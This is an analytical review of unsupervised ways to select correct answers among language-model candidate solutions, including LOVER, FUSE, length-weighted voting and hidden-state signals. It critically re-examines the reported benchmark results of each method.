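Majority voting requires $\pi$ above 50%. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, right answers reappeared 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. These rates would lower the threshold to about 25% if each problem had only two possible answers, but real problems have more.

Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all twenty combinations of five models and four benchmarks, and prefix consistency was the best predictor of correctness in fifteen. Iwase and colleagues measure its advantage mainly in tokens. The $n = 3$ version needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting, including the regenerated ones, to get 99% of the improvement that voting eventually achieves over a single answer. It helped little where a single answer was already nearly as accurate as the vote, and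 for one model on AIME 2025 it needed more tokens than voting.

### Weighting votes by length

Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, use only the final answers and the number of tokens in each solution. Several studies have found that longer solutions are more often wrong. Models that are stuck may keep repeating themselves, and longer reasoning offers more opportunities for error. The method gives candidate $i$ a voting weight of

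$$\sigma(w_0 + w_1\ell_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is its length relative to the average, in standard deviations. The average and standard deviation come from the first question and then stay fixed.

Initially, $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = -1$. A solution one standard deviation shorter than average gets a weight of 0.73, and one that is one standard deviation longer gets 0.27, so two short solutions could outweigh three long ones by 1.46 to 0.81. For each new question, the method labels the solutions that agree with the majority "correct" and the others "incorrect", adjusts $w_0$ and $w_1$ to fit these pseudo-labels, and then takes the weighted vote.

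| Candidates per question | Type of model | Majority voting | Starting weights only | Adapted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Reasoning | 57.1% | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| 4 | Reasoning | 71.8% | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| 10 | Instruction-tuned | 56.7% | 60.9% | 62.4% |

The fixed assumption that shorter is better accounts for about half to three quarters of each gain. The largest gain is also less certain than it looks, because Parascandolo and colleagues took the majority-vote figures in the first and last rows from earlier papers, and some of the difference may come from different candidate solutions.

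The method would work poorly on LOVER's branched candidates. In the example about the glasses, the shortest candidates are the bare answers, which are all wrong. The starting weights would favour them, and adaptation would favour them even more because they are also the majority.

### Verifiers that learn from output probabilities

A process reward model scores each step of a solution and normally learns from step labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, replace the labels with a language model's own predictions. They place a marker after each step, "+" for correct or "−" for incorrect, and read the probability the model gives to each marker, scaled so that the two add up to 1. The score for a first mistake at step $j$ is

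$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

For a solution with no mistakes, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all the steps.

Candidate 3 has the steps "12 − 2 = 10" and "10 × 2 = 20". If the model gives "+" a probability of 0.3 after the first step and 0.8 after the second, the probability of a first mistake is 0.7 at the first step and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 at the second, which leaves 0.24 for no mistake. The most probable verdict, a mistake at the first step, is correct because that step leaves out the gift.

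Gadetsky and colleagues score several marked solutions together in one text, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. The joint score can be high merely because every solution has the same marking, a shortcut like those in CCS and LOVER, so they add a correction. They then fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to predict markings with high joint scores, using the solutions in PRM800K without their labels. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs. The finished verifier reads its own last-layer hidden states, so it uses a language model's outputs as a training signal but not as input.

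The largest reported gain over majority voting is 6.9 points, for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 256 generations per question. That result used a tree search in which the verifier also guided generation. Ordinary best-of-N selection gained 4.1 points. The benefit was weaker with larger generating models. In a test with eight candidates from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for mathematics, the verifier averaged 60.1%, about the same as the 60.0% from an otherwise similar verifier trained with step labels. Both were about nine points below the 69.1% ceiling.

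FUSE, by contrast, combines verifiers that already exist. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, estimate each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Suppose each verifier gives a candidate either 1 or −1. If the verifiers make their mistakes independently, any agreement beyond chance must come from the fact that they all track the truth. The covariance of verifiers $j$ and $k$, which measures how much their verdicts rise and fall together, is then

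$$\Sigma_{jk} = u_j u_k, \qquad u_j = \sqrt{1-b^2}\,(2\pi_j - 1).$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the average of verifier $j$'s accuracy on correct candidates and its accuracy on incorrect ones, and $b$ is the share of correct candidates minus the share of incorrect ones.

Suppose half the candidates are right, so that $b = 0$, and three verifiers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their values of $u$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives covariances of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Someone who knows only the covariances and $b$ can recover the first verifier's value:

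$$u_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{13}}{\Sigma_{23}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12}} = 0.8$$

This corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. When $b$ is unknown, it can be inferred from the agreement among groups of three verifiers. Reversing the sign of every $u$ would fit the covariances equally well, so FUSE chooses the sign by assuming that more than half of the verifiers are better than chance.

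Real verifiers share some of their mistakes, so when FUSE converts their scores to 1 or −1, it chooses cutoffs that reduce a measurable sign of this dependence. It then estimates each candidate's probability of being right from three verifiers at a time, averages these estimates, and uses the averages as pseudo-labels to set each verifier's weight. If most verifiers give high scores to the same kind of wrong answer, FUSE can still treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

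Lee and colleagues used FUSE to combine scores from up to 33 verifiers and choose among 100 candidates from two Llama models on five benchmarks. FUSE beat majority voting by 10.0 to 19.4 points. By my calculation from their results, averaging the verifiers' scores beat majority voting by 9.1 points on average, and FUSE beat it by 13.2. Most of the gain therefore came from using other models' scores. FUSE uses no labels, but its verifiers include reward models, which usually learn from labelled data.

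### What each method needs

| Method | Extra computation | Access to the generating model | Main result against majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVER | Training a probe; processing two short assertions per candidate | Hidden states | 3.3 points higher on average |
| CoT-Decoding | Almost none | Top two probabilities for the answer tokens | 3.9 points higher on GSM8K with the same candidates |
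| Self-certainty | Almost none | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every token | 0.7 points higher on MATH |
| DeepConf | Almost none; early stopping can save tokens | Top probabilities at every token | Little change with 128 candidates |
| Prefix consistency | Rewriting about a quarter of each solution | Full reasoning text and the ability to continue it | Similar accuracy with 4.6 times fewer tokens |
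| Length-conditioned voting | 0.6 milliseconds per question | Final answers and token counts | 1.8 to 5.7 points higher |
| Unsupervised process reward model | Training a 14-billion-parameter verifier and running it on every candidate | Text only | 4.1 points higher for a 1-billion-parameter model |
| FUSE | Running up to 33 verifiers on every candidate | Text only | 10.0 to 19.4 points higher |

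The gains were measured with different models, benchmarks and numbers of candidates, so they can't be used to rank the methods. FUSE's lead also reflects its use of much more computation than LOVER. Some of its verifiers may encode information that the generating model lacks, while LOVER can use only what that model encodes.

Wang and colleagues tested LOVER against only one other method in the table, CoT-Decoding, so their results don't show whether selecting by hidden states works better than selecting by confidence over the whole solution, regeneration or length. Comparing LOVER with length-conditioned voting would be especially informative, because a probe could also learn to detect length.

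## Results on reasoning benchmarks

Across three language models and four benchmarks, LOVER was on average 3.3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting over the same candidates, and 2.9 points more accurate than CoT-Decoding. Wang and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all released in 2024. The difference between LOVER and majority voting ranged from slightly below zero to 9.3 points in LOVER's favor, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

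### The four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Introduced | Type of question | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2021 | Grade-school word problems | 7,000 | 1,319 |
| iGSM | 2024 | Computer-generated word problems | 1,500 | 400 |
| HotpotQA | 2018 | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles | 3,000 | 458 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | Multiple choice with ten options | Over 9,000, including validation | 2,807 |

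The iGSM problems link invented quantities, such as the number of cells in an albatross's spinal cord. The program that generates them has an adjustable limit on how many arithmetic operations a solution can need. Wang and colleagues generated 100 test problems at each of four limits (2, 4, 8 and 16) but used a limit of 8 for all the training problems.

The HotpotQA experiments left out the Wikipedia articles, so the language model had to answer from memory. MMLU-Pro has no training set, so four of its 14 subjects (computer science, physics, history and biology) were used for testing and the other ten for training and validation. The MMLU-Pro results therefore also test whether a probe works on subjects it wasn't trained on.

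### LOVER, voting and the supervised probe

The table gives accuracy for majority voting, for CoT-Decoding and LOVER with the sum rule, and for LOVER's probe trained with correctness labels.

| Model | Benchmark | Majority voting | CoT-Decoding | LOVER | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 43.82% | 47.76% | 53.14% | 61.18% |
| | iGSM | 34.50% | 36.75% | 41.25% | 44.50% |
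| | HotpotQA | 76.86% | 76.86% | 77.95% | 82.96% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 41.07% | 41.43% | 41.82% | 41.93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 75.96% | 71.11% | 79.97% | 83.24% |
| | iGSM | 39.00% | 40.50% | 42.50% | 43.75% |
| | HotpotQA | 81.00% | 78.16% | 83.80% | 82.96% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 50.58% | 54.61% | 55.61% | 55.86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 89.46% | 89.76% | 91.43% | 92.11% |
| | iGSM | 51.00% | 51.00% | 52.00% | 54.25% |
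| | HotpotQA | 83.41% | 82.09% | 82.75% | 83.62% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 57.00% | 58.81% | 61.24% | 61.13% |
| Mean | | 60.3% | 60.7% | 63.6% | 65.6% |

LOVER beat CoT-Decoding in all twelve combinations and majority voting in eleven. The exception was HotpotQA with Qwen, where majority voting answered three more questions correctly, although Wang and colleagues write that LOVER was the most accurate in every scenario.

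The LOVER paper also states that LOVER reaches 95% of the supervised probe's accuracy on average, though its table gives 97%. However, majority voting already reaches 91% of the probe's accuracy without any training, so the percentage makes LOVER's contribution look larger than it is. The supervised probe beats majority voting by 5.3 points on average, and LOVER closes 3.3 points (62%) of that gap. It closes 52% of the gap with Mistral, 80% with Llama and 64% with Qwen.

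The supervised probe is only an approximate ceiling, since LOVER beat it on HotpotQA with Llama and, by three questions, on MMLU-Pro with Qwen. The real limit for any selector is pass@N, but the paper reports only one such figure, a pass@10 of 91.43% for Qwen on GSM8K. That figure is doubtful, and it is lower than the supervised probe's accuracy.

On MMLU-Pro, LOVER scored within 0.3 points of the supervised probe with all three models. Training the probe on correctness labels from ten subjects therefore gave it almost no advantage when it was tested on four others. On GSM8K with Mistral, where the training and test questions were of the same kind, the supervised probe scored eight points higher than LOVER.

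Under the max rule, LOVER averaged 59.1%, slightly below majority voting, so the probe's scores are more useful for adjusting a vote than for replacing it. Wang and colleagues report that LOVER with the max rule outperforms CoT-Decoding in 40% of cases. In their table, it beats the sum version of CoT-Decoding in three of twelve cases and the max version in eleven.

Five of LOVER's accuracies on GSM8K and HotpotQA, four of them for Llama, don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers. With 458 HotpotQA questions, for example, 383 correct answers would be 83.62% and 384 would be 83.84%, but the table gives 83.80%. The five figures could be typing errors or averages over several runs. Each is less than 0.05 percentage points from a possible value, so the discrepancies don't affect the comparison.

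### Which differences could be chance

A different set of test questions would have given somewhat different accuracies. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error, a measure of the typical size of this variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

It is about 1 point on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, 2 points on HotpotQA and 2.5 points on iGSM.

These figures describe the uncertainty of one accuracy. When two methods answer the same questions, the uncertainty of the difference depends on how often only one of them is right. Suppose LOVER is right and voting wrong on $b$ questions, and voting is right and LOVER wrong on $c$ questions. A standard test calculates

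$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

Wang and colleagues don't report $b$ and $c$, but the accuracies limit how large they can be. On GSM8K with Qwen, LOVER got 1,206 questions right and voting got 1,180, so $b-c$ is 26. Voting made 139 errors and LOVER made 113, so $b+c$ is at most 252. Therefore $z$ is at least 1.6, and it exceeds 2 if the methods differed on fewer than 169 questions.

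In four combinations (GSM8K with Mistral and Llama, and MMLU-Pro with Llama and Qwen), LOVER's lead is too large to put down to chance even with the most disagreement possible. In three others (iGSM with Qwen, and HotpotQA with Mistral and Qwen), the two methods are at most five questions apart, which is too few to count as evidence for either. Whether chance could explain the remaining five results, including the 26-question lead, depends on the amount of disagreement, which is unknown.

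LOVER leads in eleven of twelve combinations, which makes the smaller gains somewhat more credible, although the three results for each benchmark use the same questions and so are not independent. The test also doesn't account for differences between training runs, which the paper doesn't report.

### Harder problems

The iGSM results with Mistral show how LOVER's gain changes as problems get harder. The last column gives the net reduction in errors as a share of the errors that voting made.

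| Operation limit | Majority voting | LOVER | Gain in points | Relative gain | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 67% | 12 | 21.8% | 27% |
| 4 | 40% | 47% | 7 | 17.5% | 12% |
| 8 | 25% | 30% | 5 | 20.0% | 7% |
| 16 | 18% | 21% | 3 | 16.7% | 4% |

LOVER's gain falls from 12 points on the easiest problems to 3 on the hardest, where it also removes a much smaller share of the errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gain does not decline significantly with difficulty, but that is true only of the relative gain, which is divided by a baseline that shrinks as the problems get harder. Each level has only 100 questions, so the 3-point gain is three more correct answers.

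The decline could mean that the probe judges long solutions less well, or that hard problems have fewer correct candidates. Pass@N at each level would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it. Training at the limit of 8 gave no visible advantage at that level, since the gain there was smaller than on the easier problems.

The operation limit is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it sets only a maximum. The sample problem for a limit of 2 requires no arithmetic: it states that each mahi-mahi has 3 radial carpals, adds some irrelevant facts, and asks how many radial carpals a mahi-mahi has.

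The generator for the other sample problem appears to use arithmetic modulo 23, in which numbers start again from 0 after 22, but the printed question doesn't mention this. In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues print a solution whose last step multiplies 6 by 18 and gets 16. The ordinary product is 108, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23.

If the language models saw the questions in that form, correct ordinary arithmetic would have counted as wrong whenever the result went above 22. This would probably affect longer problems more often, which could account for some of the fall in accuracy. It would lower every method's accuracy, so it wouldn't necessarily favour LOVER. But the iGSM figures would be a poor guide to how well the models reason, and the supervised probe's labels would be wrong in the same cases.

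### More candidates and larger models

Wang and colleagues varied the number of candidate solutions per question on GSM8K with Mistral. LOVER beat majority voting at every number they tried, by an average of 6.4 points. It beat CoT-Decoding only with more than five candidates, by an average of 3.9 points.

Both averages are smaller than the 9.3- and 5.4-point leads in the main results, so LOVER's advantage must have been smaller at some other numbers of candidates. If there are only a few candidates, none may be correct. On this evidence, someone who can generate only five candidates would have little reason to train a probe instead of using the answer-token probabilities.

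The tests of model size covered five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. LOVER's average gain across them was 1.7 points, close to its 1.6-point average gain for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the main table.

Wang and colleagues add that LOVER makes the 7-billion-parameter model about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter one. This does not necessarily save computation. The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so ten solutions from the smaller model take about twice as much as one solution of the same length from the larger model. But the smaller model needs less memory, which may matter more to someone with a single graphics card.

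### Transfer to other tasks

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a trained probe works on types of question absent from its training data. They used Mistral and six tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 collection chosen to be difficult for language models of the time. Causal Judgement has 187 questions and the others have 250 each.

| Task | Possible answers | Majority voting | CoT-Decoding | LOVER |
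|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean Expressions | True or false | 61.6% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Web of Lies | Yes or no | 25.6% | 39.6% | 44.8% |
| Navigate | Yes or no | 49.6% | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| Causal Judgement | Yes or no | 45.9% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Object Counting | A number | 46.0% | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | A number | 12.0% | 11.6% | 12.4% |

The LOVER paper understates the method's average improvement over voting, giving it as 2.5% when the figures in the paper's own table average 9.2 points. LOVER's average lead over CoT-Decoding is 1.1 points, which gives little support for the claim of strong generalisation. Across all 1,437 questions, LOVER got 17 more right than CoT-Decoding, and 13 of those were in Web of Lies.

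In Web of Lies, the model must decide whether a person is telling the truth, given a chain of statements about who lies. Guessing should be right about half the time, yet voting scored 25.6% and LOVER 44.8%. This may be because many of Mistral's solutions didn't end in a readable "yes" or "no", which strict answer matching would count as wrong. Wang and Zhou found that PaLM 2 scored 53.6% on the same task with greedy decoding, about what guessing would give.

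If unreadable answers are the reason, some of LOVER's 19-point gain over voting may come from selecting candidates that give any answer at all. That would be useful, but it is much easier than recognising sound reasoning. CoT-Decoding, which uses only the answer tokens, beat voting by 14 points.

On Navigate, which asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, LOVER's 57.6% is only moderately better than guessing, given a standard error of about 3 points for a task of this size. On Multi-Step Arithmetic, all three methods scored about 12%, probably because few questions had a correct candidate. Wang and Zhou noticed that PaLM 2 tended to calculate such expressions from left to right instead of following the order of operations. If Mistral does the same, its candidates share an error that no selector can correct.

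The paper doesn't specify which of the four training sets the transferred probe came from, and it gives no results for the supervised probe on these tasks. That comparison would be useful because a supervised probe might adapt to the details of its training questions and so transfer less well than a label-free one. On MMLU-Pro, labels made almost no difference on new subjects, which is compatible with that possibility.

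### The weak starting points on GSM8K

On GSM8K, LOVER beats greedy decoding by 37, 44 and 30 points for Mistral, Llama and Qwen, which is much more than it gains over voting. Most of the improvement over greedy decoding makes up for the lack of a prompt that asks for reasoning. The models can do much better with a single answer if they first see a few worked examples.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports such results. With eight worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.5% and Mistral 7B scored 53.2%, though the version of Mistral may differ from the one in the LOVER tests. *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, a page of test results for vLLM (software that runs language models), reports 72.9% for Qwen with five examples.

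| Model | Greedy, no examples | Majority voting | LOVER | One answer after worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.2% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.7% | 89.5% | 91.4% | 72.9% |

With Mistral, a single prompted answer was as accurate as LOVER's choice from several unprompted ones. With Llama, the prompted answer was 4.5 points more accurate than LOVER's choice and also beat the supervised probe. Anyone using these two models to solve grade-school problems would do better to change the prompt first.

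Qwen is an exception, since LOVER scores well above the prompted figure of 72.9%. But majority voting without any examples also beats that figure, by 17 points, so it may understate what one well-prompted answer can achieve. Scores for the same model vary a lot with the prompt format and the rule for extracting answers. For example, Wang and Zhou measured 31.2% for an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B with greedy decoding and no examples, almost twice the figure in the LOVER tests.

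LOVER and majority voting chose from the same candidates, so the weak baseline does not invalidate the comparison between them. But some of LOVER's lead may come from detecting which candidates include reasoning steps, and that part would disappear if all candidates included them.

MMLU-Pro offers a fairer test in this respect. Greedy decoding scored 37.7% with Mistral and 45.7% with Llama on the four test subjects. The Llama Team reported 36.9% and 48.3% for the whole benchmark, using five worked examples. The subjects differ, but the LOVER tests clearly did not start from unusually low accuracy. LOVER beat voting on MMLU-Pro by 0.8 points with Mistral, 5.0 with Llama and 4.2 with Qwen. The Llama and Qwen leads are among the four results that chance cannot easily explain, and these two are better evidence for LOVER than the larger gain on GSM8K with Mistral.

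### Newer models

All three models are more than two years old, and unlike many current models, none was trained to reason at length before answering. Wang and colleagues published their code, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no published independent replication of LOVER or test of it on a newer reasoning model.

GSM8K would be a poor choice for such a test because newer models leave little room for improvement on it. *HSRM* (2026) describes a small verifier that reads the hidden states of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. As the models grew, the verifier's accuracy at choosing among eight GSM8K solutions approached pass@8. Even in the LOVER tests, voting with Qwen2.5 was within three points of the supervised probe. Harder benchmarks would leave more room for improvement, but their questions are more likely to have no correct candidate, which breaks one of LOVER's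 training assumptions.

Althoubi recently tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat plain majority voting after a correction for the number of comparisons. Before the correction, five looked significant, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weights almost never changed the winning answer, and when they did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time.

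LOVER with the sum rule is also a weighted vote, but its weights come from a trained probe. Its gains with the 2024 models show that such weights can help when the candidates vary and a vote over them is often wrong. Althoubi's results suggest that the same gains may not appear when the candidates mostly agree.

Another hidden-state probe, on the newer Qwen3-14B, had mixed results in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. It beat majority voting narrowly on TriviaQA and by 0.9 points on a second set of factual questions, but did worse than voting by 0.3 and 3.4 points on two others. The paper used the probe's scores in the same way as LOVER's max rule, which also did slightly worse than voting on average, so these results don't show how summing the same scores would have performed.

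## Other selectors that read hidden states

Several other methods choose among candidate solutions by reading hidden states. Some train no probe and instead calculate a score from how far apart the hidden states lie and how they move as the model works. Others train a probe with correctness labels. These trained probes can't replace LOVER where labels are missing, but they help show how much information about correctness the hidden states contain. Nobody appears to have compared any of these methods directly with LOVER, so majority voting has to be the common baseline.

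### Similarity within an answer group

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, start from the idea that an answer is more trustworthy if the candidates that reach it have similar hidden states. Their method takes the hidden state just before each candidate states its final choice. If $n_a$ of the $N$ candidates give the answer $a$, its score is

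$$V_a = \lambda C_a + (1-\lambda)\frac{n_a}{N}, \qquad C_a = \frac{1}{n_a(n_a-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\cos(h_i, h_j),$$

where the sum covers the pairs of candidates in the group. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is majority voting, and larger values give similarity more influence.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.9 for the two beekeeper candidates that answer 18 and 0.6 for the three that answer 20. With $\lambda = 0.43$, the average best value for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 scores 0.58 and 20 scores 0.54, so the method corrects the vote. These similarities may be optimistic, because the three candidates that answer 20 all leave out the gift, while the two correct ones reach 18 by different steps. The wrong group could easily be the more similar one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail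 when a model is systematically wrong.

When only one candidate gives a particular answer, there is nothing to compare it with, and the formula for $C_a$ divides by zero. Jiang and colleagues remark that with $\lambda = 1$ a lone answer would always win, which implies that they give it the maximum similarity. The answer 9 would then score 0.53, close to the score for the answer 20.

Representation Consistency treats differences between candidates with the same answer as evidence, whereas LOVER's intra-group penalty trains the probe to ignore them.

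Jiang and colleagues tested four models on multiple-choice questions about common sense, medicine, everyday situations and academic subjects. They drew 6 or 12 responses per question, often with several wordings of the instruction to reason step by step. The table covers only contested questions, where the responses gave different answers. The "sparse" version first passes each hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses it as a small number of active features. In the last column, hidden states are replaced by a separate language model that reads two responses and estimates the probability that one entails the other.

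| Model | Majority voting | Raw hidden states | Sparse features | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% | +1.84 | +1.73 | +1.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.7% | +0.89 | +1.10 | +0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.6% | +1.32 | +1.40 | +1.07 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.3% | +0.76 | +0.89 | +0.55 |

The text-only version gains 0.9 points on average, compared with 1.2 for raw hidden states and 1.3 for sparse features, so about 70% of the benefit is available without access to the model's internals. The gains would be smaller across a whole benchmark. If responses disagreed on 40% of the questions, for example, Llama's 1.84 points would shrink to about 0.7.

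Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties. Votes over 6 responses often tie, and Jiang and colleagues settled ties by taking the last answer, so any signal slightly better than chance would help on those questions. The gains were clearer with 6 responses than with 12, although the weaker baseline with 6 responses could also explain that.

Representation Consistency relies partly on labels. Jiang and colleagues used the correct answers to half the questions to choose $\lambda$ and the layer, then measured accuracy on the other half. The best $\lambda$ varied with the model and the dataset, so someone without labels would have to guess it.

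The sparse features match an outside judgement of coherence much better than the raw states do, yet they barely improve selection. Jiang and colleagues took questions where 12 responses split almost evenly between two answers and asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 which group's reasoning was more coherent. DeepSeek-R1 chose the group with the more similar sparse features 82% to 99% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, and the group with the more similar raw states 45% to 73% of the time. Since the accuracy gains were almost equal, coherence in this sense seems to be a poor predictor of which answer is right.

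### Change from layer to layer

Chain-of-Embedding, which *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-evaluation* introduced at the ICLR conference in 2025, scores each candidate separately. It averages the hidden states of the candidate's tokens at each layer and follows the average from the first layer to the last. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, write its two ingredients as

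$$\text{Mag} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=2}^{L}\frac{\|h_l - h_{l-1}\|}{\|h_L - h_1\|}, \qquad \text{Ang} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=2}^{L}\frac{\theta(h_l, h_{l-1})}{\theta(h_L, h_1)},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\theta$ the angle between two vectors. Mag compares the length of the path with the straight-line distance between its ends, and Ang does the same for changes of direction. One version of the score subtracts Ang from Mag.

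Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tested that version on newer models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing would give 0.5. On MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.73 and 0.68 for two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, respectively. For three Qwen3 reasoning models, it was 0.37, 0.42 and 0.29.

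Reversing a score with an AUROC of 0.29 would give a useful 0.71, but the user can't tell from the formula whether to reverse it. This is the polarity problem again. The correct sign can differ even between two reasoning models of the same size. On AIME 2025, Vilas and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.80 for Mag with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.30 with Qwen3-14B. LOVER's inter-group loss usually avoids this problem.

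### Change along the reasoning trace

Vilas and colleagues follow the hidden states through time instead. They divide a reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, into segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states within each segment. Let $s_1, \dots, s_N$ be the averages for the $N$ segments at one layer, $v_n = s_n - s_{n-1}$ the change from one segment to the next, and $u = s_N - s_1$ the overall change. Their three signals are

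$$\text{Net} = \frac{\|u\|}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N}\|v_n\|, \qquad \text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\cos(v_n, u),$$

each averaged over all the layers. Two invented traces with three segments and two-number hidden states show the difference.

| Segment averages | Net | Cumulative | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1.5, 2), (3, 4) | 1.67 | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4) | 1.67 | 7 | 0.7 |

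Both traces end in the same place, but the second takes a less direct path. Vilas and colleagues found that correct traces tend to have higher Net and Aligned values and lower Cumulative values, meaning that their hidden states end farther from where they started and get there more directly.

All three signals also depend on the length of the trace. Suppose every change has magnitude 1 and is at right angles to the others. After $m$ changes, Cumulative is $m$, Net is $\sqrt{m}/(m+1)$ and Aligned is $1/\sqrt{m}$. Going from 4 changes to 16 raises Cumulative from 4 to 16 and lowers Net from 0.40 to 0.24 and Aligned from 0.50 to 0.25. A longer trace therefore scores worse on every signal even if its steps are no less direct.

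Across three reasoning models and three benchmarks, the signals had average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74. The best of three confidence measures, taken from the answer's first token, averaged 0.59. The signals' AUROCs were highest for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025, between 0.91 and 0.95.

These AUROCs pool solutions to different questions, which can make a signal look better at selection than it is. For example, an easy question might have four correct solutions out of five, and a hard one only one out of five. A signal that gives every solution to the easy question a score of 0.9 and every solution to the hard one 0.1 has a pooled AUROC of 0.80. But it cannot help choose among the solutions to either question, because it gives all five the same score.

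Vilas and colleagues also tested selection. Their procedure generates solutions one at a time and accepts the first whose signal passes a threshold. If none of five solutions passes, it takes a majority vote. The table gives the results on AIME 2025, including those from always picking the shortest of the five.

| Model | Majority voting | Shortest | Net | Cumulative | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
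| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 56.7% | 50.0% | 61.9% | 58.7% | 60.3% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 80.0% | 70.0% | 79.4% | 81.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.0% | 80.0% | 79.4% | 84.1% | 80.9% |

With Qwen3-14B, solution length alone accounts for most of the improvement. With the other two models, choosing the shortest solution did much worse than the vote, while the trajectory signals mostly beat the vote, so the signals must contain information besides length.

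AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The comparison is also slightly uneven. Vilas and colleagues set aside 30% of the problems to calibrate the threshold and repeated this three times. The percentages for the trajectory signals are consistent with testing on the remaining 21 problems each time, whereas those for voting are consistent with testing on all 30. Some of the difference may therefore come from which problems were in the test sets.

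Calibration requires knowing the correct answers, although perhaps not for many problems. When the calibration set contained fewer than 15 wrong answers, Vilas and colleagues used the signal's median as the threshold, which needs no labels. They may have done this often for AIME, where they had nine calibration problems. The user still has to know whether high or low values are better, but this direction was the same for all three models, unlike with Chain-of-Embedding.

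The token savings are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. On average across models, benchmarks and signals, the procedure used 48% fewer tokens than a vote over five solutions and was 2.6 points more accurate. On GPQA Diamond, its accuracy was within about two points of the vote's in either direction.

The signals appear early enough to identify weak solutions before they finish. Vilas and colleagues also started five solutions, paused each after 2,000 tokens, and used a classifier trained with correctness labels to choose one to finish. On AIME 2025, this method solved two more problems than the five-way vote with the distilled model and one more with each of the other models, while using 50% to 69% fewer tokens.

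### Change from token to token

Averaging over 500 tokens may hide brief changes, and averaging over layers may hide changes that occur at only a few depths. Furuya and Tanimura's score, called StALT, uses every token and gives more weight to the layers that change the hidden state most. For token $t$ and layer $l$, let

$$\Delta^{\text{time}}_{t,l} = \|h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l\|, \qquad \Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,l} = \|h_t^l - h_t^{l-1}\|.$$

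The first quantity measures the change since the previous token, and the second measures the change since the previous layer. A weighted sum over the layers then gives one number per token:

$$m_t = \sum_l W_{t,l}\,\Delta^{\text{time}}_{t,l}, \qquad W_{t,l} = \frac{\exp(\Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,l}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,k}/\tau)}.$$

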